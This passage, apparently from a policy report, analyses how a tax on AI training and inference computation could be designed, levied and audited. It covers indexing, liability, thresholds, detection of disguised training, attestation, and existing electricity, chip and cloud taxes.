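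A fall of 30 per cent a year is close to the recent record. Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 45 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, or 49 per cent after inflation. Those rates imply that the cost of an operation fell by 31 to 33 per cent a year. The estimate uses purchase prices and maximum speeds, so the cost of rented computation may have fallen at a different rate. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's margin of error for the inflation-adjusted trend runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year. A charge of $0.10 that kept pace with inflation would be about a third of the cost after five years at the low end of that range and nine-tenths at the high end.

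Fixed thresholds have the same problem. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million in chip time at $2 per chip-hour. If that cost fell by 30 per cent a year, it would be $2.3 million after five years, and many more companies could afford to cross the threshold.

A legislature could write an annual cut of 30 per cent in the tax rate into the law, but its forecast of costs might be wrong. If costs fell by only 20 per cent a year, the tax would shrink to under 4 per cent of cost after five years. If they fell by 40 per cent a year, it would rise to 16 per cent.

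Indexing the charge to a published price would avoid the forecast. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes of the rent for three Nvidia chips. The indexes combine prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contracts. But one chip's rent is a poor guide to the cost of an operation. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on Nvidia's newer GB300 in late 2025 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. A tax index would have to divide each chip's price by its performance and average the results over the chips that companies use.

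The tax could also be indexed to token prices, which Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks daily. But Phillips (2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*) reports that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during the year, so the choice of index would have determined whether the tax went up or down.

A percentage tax on the price of computation needs no index. At 7 per cent, Fernhill would pay about $6 million on its $83 million of chip time, and if the same run later cost $14 million, it would pay about $1 million. But a company using its own chips pays no rent for the government to tax. Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax covering such internal use makes sense only if it is charged per unit of computation. A tax authority could instead estimate what the company would have paid on the open market, but it would then need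 an index again.

Whether a government would want the charge to follow prices depends on the purpose of the tax. A government seeking steady revenue from AI spending would want this. If the aim is to tax strain on the electricity grid, the charge should follow the energy used per operation. If the concern is what a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP can do, the charge should not fall just because chips become cheaper.

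### Who should owe the tax

The taxpayer legally owes the tax, and the remitter sends the money to the government. Faivre and Cen note that shoppers owe sales tax and shops remit it. Similarly, Fernhill could owe a FLOP tax that its cloud provider adds to the monthly bill and remits.

The owner of the chips is relatively easy to find, but it may be a finance company that leases them out and never learns what they compute. A data-centre operator may know just as little if it rents out only floor space, power and cooling. Either would need its customer's figures on the computation used, or have to pay tax as if the chips always ran at maximum speed.

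A cloud provider knows much more, often including whether a job is training or inference. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers both audit and collect their token tax, and the same arrangement would suit a FLOP tax. It would again miss companies that use their own chips. Faivre and Cen point out that if the tax applied only to computation that companies buy, large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres. The law would have to treat such a firm as its own cloud provider.

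Only the developer can add up the computation used to train a model on several clouds, so any tax schedule based on model size needs a definition of "developer" and a tax return from each one. Faivre and Cen worry that a tax on all training would discourage firms from adapting models to their own needs. At the flat rate, though, the hospital software firm that fine-tuned Fernhill's model would owe about $120, so the paperwork would deter it more than the tax.

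Faivre and Cen also consider using companies' own advertising to determine who owes the tax. A firm that advertised AI products would owe tax on all its data-centre activity, which would make exaggerated marketing expensive. But a laboratory that trained models and sold nothing would not be taxed.

Taxing the seller of the finished service would reach foreign developers through their local customers. But a seller that builds its product on another company's model usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, so it can't calculate the FLOP used. A tax on tokens or revenue would suit sellers better.

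A flat tax is most practical if the company that runs the computation is liable and the cloud provider collects the tax. Rates that rise for large models would require the developer to file a separate tax return.

### When the tax falls due and how to add up shared runs

Fernhill's liability could build up as its chips run, like an electricity bill. Over the 87 days of training it would owe about $69,000 a day, whether or not the model turned out well. If the tax fell due only when training ended, companies could argue about when that was, because developers often keep adjusting a model after release. A tax due on release would miss abandoned runs and models that a company kept for its own use.

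Allowances and thresholds complicate a running bill. Fernhill would pass 10^25 FLOP on the fifteenth day. It would start paying then if the tax had an allowance, but with a threshold it would immediately owe $1 million for the previous two weeks. A company unsure how long its run would last could make estimated payments and settle the difference afterwards, as many businesses do with income tax.

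If every company had its own allowance of 10^25 FLOP, six companies could each do a sixth of Fernhill's training and owe nothing. The allowance therefore has to apply to each model as a whole. When companies train a model in turn, the subtraction in the 2023 formula works well, as long as each company gives its records to the next. When they train it together, they can share the allowance. Two equal partners in Fernhill's run would each owe $2.5 million at the flat rate.

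Models derived from several others are harder to assess against a threshold. *Beyond Training* cites researchers who list several ways to build a very capable model while staying below a training threshold, including enlarging a model that is already trained and reusing parts of existing ones. If a developer takes a few layers from Fernhill's model, it isn't obvious how much of the original 6 × 10^25 FLOP should count. A flat tax with no allowance would make that decision unnecessary.

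### Paying twice

Customers would end up covering the taxes on both training and inference, though no operation would be taxed twice. Fernhill's $6 million training tax, spread over the first year's tokens, adds 1.6 cents per million to the 4 cents for inference. The law could let Fernhill subtract the training tax from its inference tax, leaving about $8.6 million. Developers would then pay no extra tax for training successful models but the full amount for training abandoned ones. This deduction would defeat the purpose of a tax meant to discourage large training runs.

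Real double taxation could arise if two parties owed tax on the same operations. A law that charged both the cloud provider and the developer would need to credit one payment against the other. Two countries could also tax the same operations if one taxed computation inside its borders and the other taxed its resident developers wherever they computed. Fernhill could then owe $12 million for one training run. Tax treaties mostly deal with taxes on income and wealth, so governments would probably have to negotiate relief separately.

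### Universities and small firms

A university laboratory that rented 100 chips for a year at $2 an hour would spend about $1.75 million and perform 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With no allowance, it would owe $126,000 in tax. An annual allowance of 10^25 FLOP would eliminate that tax without anyone having to define a university or a small firm.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing only AI companies with revenue above a set level, to protect smaller businesses. They suggest waiting until AI profits become very large before phasing in the tax. Revenue is easy to check against existing accounts, but a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. A tax aimed at large training runs should therefore set its threshold by compute.

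Exempting institutions by their legal status carries a similar risk. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a blanket exemption for charities would have covered its early training runs. A company could also fund a university to train a model and then license the model. It would be safer to exempt computation up to a fixed amount for research that the university controls and publishes, and to withdraw the exemption if a company later sold the model.

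Faivre and Cen discuss exemptions for companies whose models do well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy. This would give developers a reason to improve the models as well as to shrink them. They caution that a company might learn to pass the tests without changing the underlying risk much.

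## Checking what companies report

Suppose Fernhill files an annual return under a flat tax of $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP on all its computation. It reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP for training one model and 1.5 × 10^26 for running it, and owes about $21 million. The return could be wrong because Fernhill left out some chips or understated how much computation the listed chips did. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a paper on enforcing limits on AI training, calls the first problem completeness and the second correctness.

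### From the return to the audit

An auditor would start by comparing Fernhill's list of chip serial numbers and locations with invoices, leases and the machines in the building. For rented chips, the cloud provider's bills show how many Fernhill used and for how many hours. The auditor would then check the logs of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The training run should appear there as 20,000 chips for 87 days, or about 42 million chip-hours. If the bills and inventory add up to 50 million chip-hours over that period, Fernhill has to explain the other 8 million. Electricity meters provide a rough check, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

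Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a similar procedure for US export controls, in case officials limit how much computation foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. The cloud provider gathers each customer's logs and bills and applies the chip-based formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it applies a standard figure or infers one from power use. It then checks that the customer's jobs add up to the chip-hours it billed, and reports the total FLOP twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce such audits within about a year, though a sophisticated customer could still evade them.

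China already collects figures on computing capacity nationwide. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report every quarter, inspectors visit a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial officials check electricity and data-traffic meters. But operators report the maximum speed of their equipment, not the number of operations it performed, so a FLOP tax would require more data from them.

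Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. A company evading a FLOP tax would instead want to hide working machines, so its auditor would have to search for equipment the company hadn't reported.

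A register of who owns each chip would help check what companies report, but US export officials have only a partial one. Export filings record cumulative shipments abroad, not what each site holds now. Only data centres in one special licensing programme must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

### How far chip-hours narrow the answer

Chip-hours set a ceiling on the tax. To work out the actual number of operations, the auditor also needs to know the number format and the utilisation. This table gives the possible results for Fernhill's training run.

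| What the auditor knows besides the 42 million chip-hours | Possible FLOP | Possible tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (the chips may have used 8-bit numbers) | up to 3 × 10^26 | up to $30m |
| 16-bit numbers | up to 1.5 × 10^26 | up to $15m |
| 16-bit numbers, utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent | 3 to 9 × 10^25 | $3m to $9m |
| 16-bit numbers, utilisation of 35 to 45 per cent | 5.25 to 6.75 × 10^25 | $5.25m to $6.75m |
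| 16-bit numbers, utilisation of exactly 40 per cent | 6 × 10^25 | $6m |

A 1 per cent error in chip-hours changes the tax bill by $60,000, while a five-percentage-point error in utilisation changes it by $750,000.

The range is wider for inference. At 10 per cent utilisation, Fernhill would need about 46,000 chips all year to serve its customers. An auditor who knew only that utilisation was between 5 and 20 per cent would calculate a tax of $7 million to $29 million, compared with the $15 million Fernhill reported.

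Chips contain counters that record the instructions they execute, so an auditor could in principle measure operations directly, but reading the counters in detail slows the computation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one monitoring method based on detailed counters added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. At the low end of that range, Fernhill's 87-day training run would take more than three years. An auditor could still meter a few minutes of work, chosen without warning, and extrapolate.

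Irwin and colleagues rate the auditability of a FLOP tax as high and suggest it may be easier to audit than a token tax. The rating is fair for chip-hours, because buyers, sellers, landlords and power companies all keep records that an auditor can compare. It is too generous for operations, because the count depends on a utilisation figure that usually comes from the taxpayer, and the purpose of the operations is even harder to check.

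### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers charge for hardware by the hour, so they already know how many chips each customer used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how these companies could help regulators, finds that customers can barely alter such billing data, if at all. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working, and some measure how busy each chip is. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data. A provider could therefore support the chip-based figure on Fernhill's return, but it couldn't confirm that the model has 200 billion active parameters.

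If Fernhill split its training equally among three clouds, each provider would see about 14 million chip-hours and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law had an allowance for each model, someone would have to establish that the three jobs were training the same one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having cloud companies share usage data, much as banks share information to detect fraud.

Some cloud providers also develop their own models. Irwin and colleagues would give these companies the same auditing duties as other providers, but each would then be checking its own tax return. The tax authority would need an outside auditor for the companies likely to owe the most.

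### Telling training from inference

If the law taxed training more heavily than inference, a company could save money by reporting training as inference. Training includes a backward pass and repeated updates to the model's parameters, which inference lacks. These steps leave patterns in the chips' power draw and memory use that an auditor might use to catch the misreporting.

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites encouraging early results, in which classifiers were 95 per cent accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs. But it cautions that researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software than a commercial cloud would have, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error led to a report to a regulator.

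Rahman and Tajdari tested a harder case. They recorded nine standard readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, and they disguised the training in many of those runs. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else, including scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It detected only 43 to 87 per cent of training under the hardest disguises when it had not seen that type of disguise before. On jobs that used several chips, it caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training. That is reassuring for a tax on large models, although the biggest machines in the experiment had eight chips and Fernhill's run uses 20,000.

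These readings come through software that the chips' owner controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that software by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data.

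They also tried four ways to make training look like inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. This slowdown matters more for a tax than the detection rates. Even if training slowed by only 28 per cent, Fernhill would have to spend more than $30 million on top of its $83 million for chip time to avoid $6 million in tax. Disguising training would save money only under a much steeper schedule, such as the squared one, which would charge Fernhill $36 million.

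Such a system would also raise false alarms about honest companies. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used a similar probe but taught its monitor only what permitted work looks like, so that anything else would trigger an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training was mixed with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, the 46,000 chips serving Fernhill's customers would set off more than 5,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would have to look for patterns that persisted across many chips. The monitor may also miss hidden training if the operator was already training a model while the monitor was learning what normal work looks like.

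Better sensors can't resolve every dispute, because the law may classify work differently from how it looks physically. When a model writes practice answers for reinforcement learning, the computation is physically the same as serving customers, but the European counting rules treat it as part of training. If Fernhill's model wrote the answers on separate chips, even a perfect classifier would label all of that work as inference. An auditor would need the scheduler logs and the company's own files to find out where the answers went.

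### How little an electricity meter proves

Power readings are much worse at measuring the amount of computation than at identifying its type, because operations differ in how much energy they use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia's A100 chips in which the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats, and by a factor of nearly two depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The same reading could therefore come from a small number of energy-intensive operations or a much larger number that use less energy each.

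Researchers have calculated how much extra computation a company could hide without its electricity use revealing it. They expressed the amount as a share of what the machine could do at maximum speed in the number format the company declared. Even if an auditor confirmed the format of the declared work, electricity readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work might use 8-bit integers, which the chip processes faster. If the hidden work used 16-bit floating-point numbers, as secret training probably would, the limit was 0.66 times that capacity.

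Those are worst cases over all possible levels of declared work. Fernhill declares 40 per cent utilisation, and if its chips behave like A100s, the formula gives 0.6 for hidden 16-bit work at that level. The meter therefore couldn't rule out that Fernhill had secretly used all of its remaining capacity, and the ceiling would stay at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure already calculated from the chip-hours.

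The calculation assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, and in a real test Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% of capacity. They could also lower the worst case to 5.9% by adding checks and assumptions. For Fernhill, that would leave about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in doubt, or $0.9 million of tax. But this requires knowing the chips' clock speed, and no method of independently checking it is ready for use.

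### Signed records from the chips

An auditor could use records signed cryptographically by the chips instead of trusting the owner's logs. Engineers call this attestation. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware checks that the manufacturer has approved its basic software. It then makes a digital fingerprint of the other software on the machine and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor elsewhere can check the signature and learn exactly which program the machine loaded.

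The program can run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read or change it. Companies already sell this technology, mainly to protect customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what such checks can do, describes the keys, approved software and attestation on Nvidia's H100. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection on the newer Blackwell chips also covers the links between chips in the same system, which large AI jobs depend on.

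Attestation identifies a program but doesn't count the operations it goes on to perform. For a FLOP tax, the protected area would have to contain an approved metering program that issued a signed receipt for each job. Researchers have sketched most of the parts:

- *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system that also signs the code and data loaded during training, so that an auditor with the full logs could check them.
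- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have the operator declare, when it loads each job, whether the job is training or inference.
- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the FLOP on all the receipts should add up to the data centre's total capacity, so that nobody could quietly delete one.

The adding-up test would work better in chip-hours. Even if Fernhill reported all its training honestly, its receipts would add up to only 40 per cent of its capacity in FLOP, so a missing receipt could easily go unnoticed. In chip-hours, the same receipts should account for nearly all of the 42 million.

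These receipts remain a proposal, and they would be least reliable for companies that run their own data centres, where the tax authority needs them most. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that trusted execution environments are not designed to withstand someone who can open the machine and tamper with it, so users must also trust whoever controls physical access. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who never touches the hardware, but a company with its own data centre could tamper with the machines that produce its receipts. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to estimate how busy a chip is without trusted hardware, but presents the result as a supplement to attestation.

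### Proving that a training run took place

An auditor can also check a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and keeps a list of the data it used. The auditor picks a stretch between two copies at random, repeats the training from the first, and checks whether the result matches the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, to protect the model. Repeating a thousandth of Fernhill's run would take about 42,000 chip-hours and cost $83,000. The auditor could also measure the FLOP per update and multiply it by the number of updates to estimate the run's total.

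*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more thorough version. After every update, the software adds a signed entry to a permanent record, with a short fingerprint of the parameters before and after. The verifier replays a random sample of the updates. If the developer had trained the model further without declaring it, the fingerprint after one update would not match the one before the next, or a replay would probably expose the change. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at the largest size it made training at most 19 per cent slower.

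Fernhill's model is a hundred times larger. If the same slowdown applied, the record could cost the company $16 million in extra chip time, more than twice the tax it was meant to verify. Occasional replays would be better value. Both methods cover only the model the developer submits. If Fernhill abandoned a training run without reporting it, the auditor would have to notice the unexplained chip-hours to detect it.

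A company could avoid sharing its model at all by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the data behind it. These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports a system that takes just under a second to prove each training update for a network with 10 million parameters. Fernhill's model has 20,000 times as many. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that adjusts only a small add-on to an existing model. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove and about 8 milliseconds to check.

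Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) presents a method meant to make them efficient enough for large language models. The method certifies how well a hidden model scores on a stated objective, such as predicting text. A tax authority would still need separate evidence of how many FLOP the developer used to reach that score.

### Where revenue could leak

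At 40 per cent utilisation, one of Fernhill's chips performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year and incurs about $1,260 in tax. With an annual allowance of 10^25 FLOP, anyone with fewer than about 800 such chips would owe nothing. The tax authority could therefore ignore most owners and concentrate on a few large ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly states that each cloud provider is likely to have only a few customers with enough computing power to train a frontier model.

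Privately owned clusters could matter a lot because the largest technology companies run much of their AI work in their own data centres. Irwin and colleagues regard models that companies host themselves as a central problem for their audits. But a large cluster is hard to hide from a tax authority, because a company that deducts the cost of its chips from its taxable profits has declared that it owns them. Leaving 20,000 chips off its FLOP return would save the company about $25 million a year but risk an obvious contradiction between the two returns. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* describes a way to look for undeclared data centres by accounting for electricity across a national grid, though its analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power.

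Computation abroad is a bigger threat to revenue, since a company can move an entire training run at once. If the law taxed resident developers wherever they computed, the auditor would depend on foreign records and might have no right to visit the site. Checking where a chip is located is easier than checking what it computes. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, and a short enough delay means the chip must be nearby. Nvidia is developing such a check. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald caution that determined owners could manipulate the delays.

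Older chips may predate any register and lack the latest security features, but each one does less taxable computation. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation it would owe about $390 a year, so hiding a thousand of them would save less than $400,000 a year. Hidden older chips would matter more to a regulator worried about secret training than to a treasury.

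Trade secrets affect how accurate the tax bill is more than how many companies pay it. Fernhill could refuse to disclose its parameter count and still support its tax return with chip-hours and utilisation. If the auditor could only narrow utilisation to between 35 and 45 per cent, the training tax could be off by about an eighth in either direction.

A lack of staff could limit checking more than anything else. The US export-control agency already struggles to carry out its checks, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that its $450 million budget request for 2027 would be enough. They suggest accrediting private auditors, but no system for doing so exists yet. A tax authority has far more experience with accounts, but it would need engineers who could challenge a company's explanation of why its chips were only 30 per cent busy.

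The law could avoid many of those arguments by presuming a standard utilisation, say 40 per cent for training, and letting companies pay less if they could document a lower figure. Companies with higher utilisation would have no reason to correct the presumption, so one that achieved 60 per cent would pay a third less than it should. For most taxpayers, the audit would mainly involve counting chip-hours, and the tax would in effect be a tax on chip-hours.

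## Taxing electricity, chips or cloud bills instead of operations

Utilities meter electricity, customs officials record the price of imported chips, and cloud companies bill customers for computing time. Taxes on these things can use existing records, whereas a FLOP tax depends on a utilisation figure that usually comes from the taxpayer. This is probably why most compute taxes that lawmakers have passed or drafted apply to electricity, chips or cloud bills.

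The table applies each kind of tax to Fernhill. The calculations assume that a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and that the chip runs non-stop for four years and either rents for $2 an hour or costs $30,000 to buy. The chips serving customers average 10 per cent utilisation. The chip price and the 3 per cent rate are illustrative.

| Tax | Training run | Year of inference | Training run if chips used half the electricity |
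|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 per 10^18 FLOP | $6m | $15m | $6m |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $0.6m | $5.7m | $0.3m |
| 25 per cent duty on chips, spread over their life | $9m | $87m | $9m |
| 3 per cent of the price of chip time | $2.5m | $24m | $2.5m |

Training takes 42 million chip-hours and inference takes about 406 million, so the three substitutes collect almost ten times as much from inference as from training. The FLOP tax collects only 2.4 times as much, because inference chips perform fewer operations per hour. Fernhill could reduce what it owes under any of the three substitutes by serving the same customers with fewer, busier chips, but its FLOP tax would stay the same.

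### Electricity

Virginia has taxed data centres' electricity at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour since 1 July 2026. The tax comes from a budget provision, the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), which runs until the end of June 2028. Fernhill's training run uses about 58 gigawatt-hours, so the tax on it would be roughly $640,000.

The power company lists the tax as a separate line on the bill, and whoever is responsible for the account owes it. That rule avoids disputes when one company owns the building and another operates it. Operators that generate their own power pay the same rate. They file a monthly tax return and report their use every quarter to the state's environmental department, which verifies it with the utility regulator.

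Virginia's general fund can keep no more than $600 million a year from the tax. The state refunds any excess, minus administrative costs, to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, revenue reaches the cap when the state's data centres use about 55 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in a year. Beyond that point, refunds would lower the average charge per kilowatt-hour as the industry used more electricity and put more strain on the grid. At 80 terawatt-hours, the average would be about 0.75 cents.

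Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*, 2026). Even at its cap, the electricity tax would recover only about 30 per cent of that. According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026), the combination has merit because the state still encourages investment but charges for some of the costs that data centres impose once running.

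Electricity use is a rough measure of those costs. Haner objects in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that the tax ignores how the power was generated and whether it came from the public grid. An earlier state Senate plan would have charged $35 to $45 per kilowatt of diesel generator capacity, depending partly on emission standards. Unlike the final tax, that plan would have given operators a reason to install cleaner generators.

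A tax per kilowatt-hour also doesn't discourage companies from reserving power they never use. Utilities may build lines and power stations for a data centre, then recover the cost from other customers if the centre's demand falls short. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on reserved capacity would encourage steadier demand. Ohio addresses the problem through utility prices, by making large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

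H.R. 10102, a bill in Congress introduced by Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would tax data centres' electricity nationwide at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. It would apply to facilities with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt, enough for about 700 of Fernhill's chips. The threshold applies to the building, so a start-up renting ten chips in a large data centre would not be exempt. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), imposes the tax "on each data center" without specifying whether the owner, operator or tenant owes it. Virginia's law is clearer on this point.

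The bill would raise about $1.76 billion a year, according to the Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas' *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), and split the money equally among federal funds for conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste, highways and energy technology. The estimate is based on current electricity use and implies a national total of 176 terawatt-hours. Virginia's data centres would account for almost a third of that if they used enough to reach the state's cap. The bill has one sponsor and was referred to three House committees on 13 August, the latest action listed on the legislative tracker LegiScan's page *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026).

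An electricity tax covers things that a FLOP tax could miss, such as cooling and arithmetic on whole numbers. It also avoids disputes over whether a job is training or inference. But neither Virginia's law nor the Salinas bill is limited to AI, so both also tax the electricity used to stream films and store bank records.

The two kinds of tax reward different improvements. If Fernhill bought chips that did the same work with half the electricity, its electricity tax would halve and its FLOP tax would not change. The electricity tax would therefore discourage large training runs less with each generation of more efficient chips. It would also start low. To match the $6 million FLOP tax on Fernhill's training run, the electricity tax would have to be about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 20 cents with the more efficient chips.

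### Chips

A chip tax falls on the capacity to compute, whether or not the owner uses it. The United States already has a tariff on some AI chips, set at 25 per cent of their value. President Trump imposed it on national-security grounds in January 2026 through the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The tariff covers advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not those imported for use in US data centres, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026).

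That exemption removes most of the potential tax base. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the United States in the first half of 2026 and paid almost none of the duty.

The tariff does apply to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Importers can't reclaim the duty when they re-export the chips, according to the National Law Review, so it works much like an export fee. An explicit export fee would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

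The data-centre exemption may not last. A review that could end it was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was preparing a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay no duty (*Lutnick*, The Korea Times, 2026).

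*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (October 2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, estimates that extending the tariffs to data centres would cost about $180 billion a year. A 25 per cent duty on processing units imported at the rate of early 2026 would come to about $72 billion, so CCIA's estimate must also reflect other goods, higher rates, growing imports or wider economic costs.

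If the exemption ended, Fernhill would owe $150 million when it imported the 20,000 chips for its training run. The $9 million in the table is the share for the 87 days of training, but Fernhill would owe the full amount even if it abandoned the run after a week. It would have a strong incentive to keep the chips running, to use old ones for longer, or to install new ones in another country. A tariff that exempts domestic producers also treats identical computations differently depending on where the chips were made. That may help American manufacturing, but it has little to do with how much computation takes place.

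A chip's performance affects the duty on it only through its price. If a new chip cost the same as the old one but performed twice as many operations, the duty per operation would halve. If its price also doubled, the duty per operation would stay the same.

### Cloud bills and data-centre receipts

Faivre and Cen discuss a sales tax on data-centre compute. Companies that rent server time would pay the tax, and the data-centre operator could collect it for the government. They think a percentage of the price would be more natural than a fixed charge per hour, because an hour on one machine can be worth much more than an hour on another. A percentage would also make the tax rise and fall with rents.

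Such a tax would reach both training and inference, whereas a tax on tokens would miss much of the work of developing a model. It would also fall directly on the company that buys the computation, while an electricity tax reaches that company only if the data centre raises its prices. Faivre and Cen present the sales tax as one of three options, alongside taxes on AI services and on data centres' electricity and water, and don't recommend one over the others.

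Some governments already tax purchases of cloud computing. Chicago applies its tax on leased property to customers who pay to use a provider's computers remotely. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States commonly tax digital and cloud services as final consumption and collect the money through the seller. Under a value-added tax, businesses can usually reclaim the tax they pay on purchases, so Fernhill would bear little or none of the tax on its rented chips. Its customers would pay tax on the finished service instead.

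A tax on purchases does not cover companies that use their own data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed a percentage tax that would apply to the largest of these companies.

His plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators at a "low single-digit rate". The largest companies would owe tax on the higher of their actual receipts and an estimated minimum. This minimum would include part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. For example, if those costs came to $1 billion and the margin was 20 per cent, a company that used all the computation itself would owe tax on $1.2 billion, even though it sold none.

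The estimate would apply to companies with, for example, more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also apply to any data centre that did more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Fernhill would fall well below both thresholds, because it would spend about $0.9 billion a year to rent the chips it needs, or about $2 billion to buy them. If it built its own data centre, it might avoid the tax, while a rival of the same size that rented its chips would probably bear part of it through higher rents.

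The plan would exempt internet infrastructure, many corporate IT departments, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. For all but the largest operators, it would also exempt the share of a data centre's assets that predates 2024. If a company had put $1 million of equipment into service in 2023 and $4 million in 2025, its tax would fall by a fifth. These rules concentrate the tax on the recent building boom, but they tie it to the age of the equipment instead of the work the equipment does.

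Wyden would also end some existing tax breaks for data centres, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. Some people who otherwise favour data-centre construction support this part. In Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute predicts that companies would build the data centres without subsidies, and analysts at the Tax Foundation want the same depreciation rules for every industry.

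Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The announcement describes the excise as a way to fund assistance for workers. The tax package is still a discussion draft.

### What US states may tax

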